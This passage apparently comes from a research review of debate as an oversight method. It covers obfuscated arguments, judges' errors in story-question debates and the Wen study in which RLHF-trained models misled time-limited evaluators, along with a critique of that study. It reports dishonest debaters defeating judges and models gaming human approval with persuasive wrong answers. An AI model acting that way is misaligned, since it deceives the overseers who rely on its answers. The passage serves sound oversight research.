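Barnes also doubted debates about texts because debaters often had an opinion but didn't really know why. She had seen this in debates where the answer depended on whether a short story implied something it didn't state. The debaters' opinions came partly from their expectations about what such a text might mean, which they couldn't justify in a debate. They also came partly from the story's style and choice of words, and people can't always tell which words influenced them.

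An honest debater in this position has to build a case after the fact, and the case may be weaker than the reading it defends. The dishonest debater may have found a false reading that is easy to support with quotations. But Barnes guessed that the single-turn result came from the debates being too short, not from this problem.

More generally, Barnes and Christiano observed that experts are justified in being 90% confident about many more things than they can demonstrate in a reasonable time through steps a layperson can check. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than an argument they could repeat.

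*FindTheFlaws* (2025) suggests that in fields where recognising patterns works better than explicit reasoning, training with debate could reward the answer that is easier to defend instead of the more accurate one. Hard questions might make this worse, because uncertain judges tend to rely on mental shortcuts. The interpretive questions in QuALITY may well present the same difficulty, but no experiment has measured how often they do.

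### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano's main finding, from debates about physics problems, was that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew to be wrong, although neither could say where the mistake was. They called this an obfuscated argument.

One illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no smaller factors, because there are none below some value $X$ and none above $X$. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. The honest debater can prove that factors exist using a test for prime numbers, but the dishonest debater can likewise reply that some step of the proof must be wrong and that it is hard to say which.

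Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to be a problem in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. In their physics examples, they saw no comparable way to tell the honest argument from the dishonest one.

Spot checks don't help much against an argument like this. Let an argument have 100 steps, one of which is false if the conclusion is wrong. A judge who checks $k$ random steps and finds them all correct has a likelihood ratio of

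$$\frac{1}{1 - k/100}.$$

Five checks give a likelihood ratio of 1.05, which moves an undecided judge from 50% to 51%. Reaching 90% takes 89 checks. The judge may also misjudge the steps they check. If they are 99% sure of each step and their chances of error are independent, they should be only 74% sure that 30 steps are all correct. Two of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments had around 30 steps when less than half of each argument had been written out.

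Buhl treats obfuscated arguments as the main threat to one part of a safety case for debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules to deal with them. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then point to a flaw in those probabilities. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so a dishonest prover gains nothing from an argument too long to check.

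The drawback is that some right answers can't be defended either. An honest prover can count on winning only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise describes the 2025 rules as a solution for problems that can be divided in a sufficiently stable way.

Obfuscated arguments probably did little to mislead judges of the story questions. A 500-character argument has room for only a few steps. Researchers who examined the debates that judges got wrong described only 4% of the human debates and 9% of the AI debates as confusing to an attentive judge. Barnes and Christiano also thought long arguments were less useful to a dishonest debater in free-form debates, where the debater can instead be ambiguous or change the subject.

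### Questions where both answers are partly right

In the two-turn experiment, writers defending a plainly false answer were at a strong disadvantage. But on questions of interpretation, such as those about the mood of a story, both answers could be correct, according to Parrish and colleagues, and judges had to choose the better or more complete one.

When a question has more than one defensible answer, both debaters can tell the truth, so neither has a lie to expose. The judge may believe everything in both arguments and still not know which answer the question writer preferred. Parrish and colleagues suspected that such questions made reading comprehension an especially difficult test for debate. They don't report how common these questions were, so it isn't clear how much of the 2022 result the questions could explain.

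Later experimenters kept only questions that everyone who read the full text had answered correctly. This should have removed many of the arguable questions, but some remained. Michael and colleagues told their judges to choose the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, so debates over ambiguous questions became arguments about what the writer had in mind, including what mistakes the writer might have made.

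### What more time would relieve

Some of the obstacles would take a judge much longer to overcome than others. The reading times below assume 260 words per minute for the story and 238 for separate extracts.

| Obstacle | What the judge would need | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Selective quotation | 100 words around each of six extracts | 2.3 minutes, if the missing words are nearby |
| Many weak hints | Ten full-length extracts | 1.8 minutes, if the rules allow ten |
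| Claim that the story never says something | The whole story | 19 minutes |
| Reading that the debater can't justify | The whole story, to form an independent impression | 19 minutes |
| Flaw that nobody can locate | 89 of 100 steps, at 30 seconds each | 45 minutes |
| Both answers partly right | A better question | No amount of reading is sure to help |

A judge with five minutes can often overcome selective quotation, but a judge with 90 seconds can't do so after reading the arguments. When the evidence consists of weak hints, the limit on extracts matters more than the time limit. Reading the whole story would let a judge check claims that something is absent from it and interpretations that the debaters haven't explained, but the judge would then no longer need the debate.

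More time also helps only if judges use it, and the 2022 judges usually stopped well before their limit. A well-chosen misleading quotation satisfies the judge, who then has no obvious reason to keep reading.

### Where judges went wrong without a time limit

Two research teams labelled the causes of human judges' wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues' published percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in their 154 human debates. Khan and colleagues had 161 wrong verdicts, about 57 from debates and the rest from consultancies.

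| Cause of a wrong verdict in debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Honest debater failed to answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Right answer hard to show with quotations | Not a category | 26% |
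| Right answer only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |

The most common cause in both experiments was outside the judge's control. Khan and colleagues found that the story often contained a quotation that the honest debater didn't use, even though it clearly proved the right answer or clearly disproved something the opponent had said. Some debaters repeated old quotations instead of presenting new ones. A judge who can't see the story can't know whether a better quotation exists, however long they study the debate.

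Inattention was also common, even though nobody was rushing the judges. In over a third of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. A strict time limit would presumably make this worse. In 4% of Khan and colleagues' wrong debate verdicts, the judge selected the wrong answer by accident, although their written explanation supported the right one.

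Stopping early is the easiest of these problems to fix. Six of the 24 wrong verdicts on human debates came after a single round, when the judge had seen only two opening statements that didn't respond to each other, as in the single-turn experiment. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggested requiring at least one more round in both situations. If an extra round had corrected all six single-round errors, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 88%, but some of those judges would surely have been wrong anyway.

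These percentages add up to more than 100% because one wrong verdict could have several causes. Michael and colleagues applied about 58 labels to 24 verdicts, or about 2.4 each. Better use of evidence by the honest debaters might therefore have prevented fewer than 46% of the errors. The percentages are also imprecise because there were so few verdicts. A 95% confidence interval around the 46% runs from about 26% to 66%, and the difference between 38% and 25% for inattention could easily be due to chance.

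The researchers assigned the labels themselves, knowing the right answer and having access to the story. An argument may look clear to someone who knows it is correct, and after a defeat one can nearly always think of a better quotation. Neither team published the same labels for debates that judges got right. If honest debaters also used evidence poorly in 46% of those debates, poor use of evidence wouldn't distinguish failures from successes. That seems unlikely, but the tallies alone don't rule it out.

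There is also no count of the dishonest debaters' mistakes. Michael and colleagues explain that finding such mistakes would mean inventing a better lie and guessing whether the judge would have believed it. Judges may have reached some of the right verdicts because the lies were weak rather than because they judged well. If so, stronger dishonest debaters could lower the judges' accuracy.

### Three minutes with a model trained for approval

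Wen and colleagues made an early measurement of how judges with three minutes respond to a model trained for approval. In one set-up, their 35 evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The reward in this set-up was modelled on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from people without a time limit.

A second set-up used a general reward based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. False positives also rose, from 46.7% to 70.2%, and the overall error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so the increase didn't come from reduced effort. Most evaluators made more errors with the trained model (71% and 76% in the two set-ups), so the result wasn't due to a few people who were easily misled.

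The published rates make it possible to estimate what an evaluator's approval was worth. If half of the model's answers were right, which is close to its reported accuracy, the first set-up's error rates imply that evaluators approved about 55% of right answers before training and 48% afterwards. The likelihood ratio of an approval was therefore

$$\frac{0.55}{0.41} \approx 1.3 \text{ before training, and } \frac{0.48}{0.65} \approx 0.7 \text{ after it.}$$

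Approval went from weak evidence that an answer was right to weak evidence that it was wrong. This is a rough estimate, because the false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both times.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding correct answers, regardless of how convincing its arguments were. On 160 of the same questions, false positives increased much less. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they weren't sure.

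All of these evaluators heard a single argument and had time to read only about a sixth of the story. The experiment therefore shows how poorly hurried people check one persuasive argument, but it did not test how they judge two competing ones.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the Wen experiment as the closest earlier result to its own subject, AI models that invent citations. It finds a similar gap between appearance and fact, since people can tell whether an answer that looks sourced really is only by checking. The usual process of collecting people's preferences leaves out that laborious step.

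Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticize the training method in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward model, the program that scored the arguments, was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story. Another AI model compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer can increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive.

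Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the original model learned so little, but it can't fully explain why that model's accuracy fell as its reward rose. The change of model or prompting must have contributed too.

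*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the criticism, appeared on the forum LessWrong, where the original researchers replied that shortened texts are common in training and that many companies can't afford longer ones. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human raters who lack the time to check a long source. A reader objected that the original paper had presented the set-up as ordinary practice rather than as deliberately limited.

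The critics found the same blind spot in the reward model of the set-up that produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, but they didn't rerun that set-up or repeat the experiment with people. Their findings make it doubtful that ordinary training would produce such misleading arguments as readily as Wen and colleagues suggested, though they don't change how the evaluators responded to those arguments.
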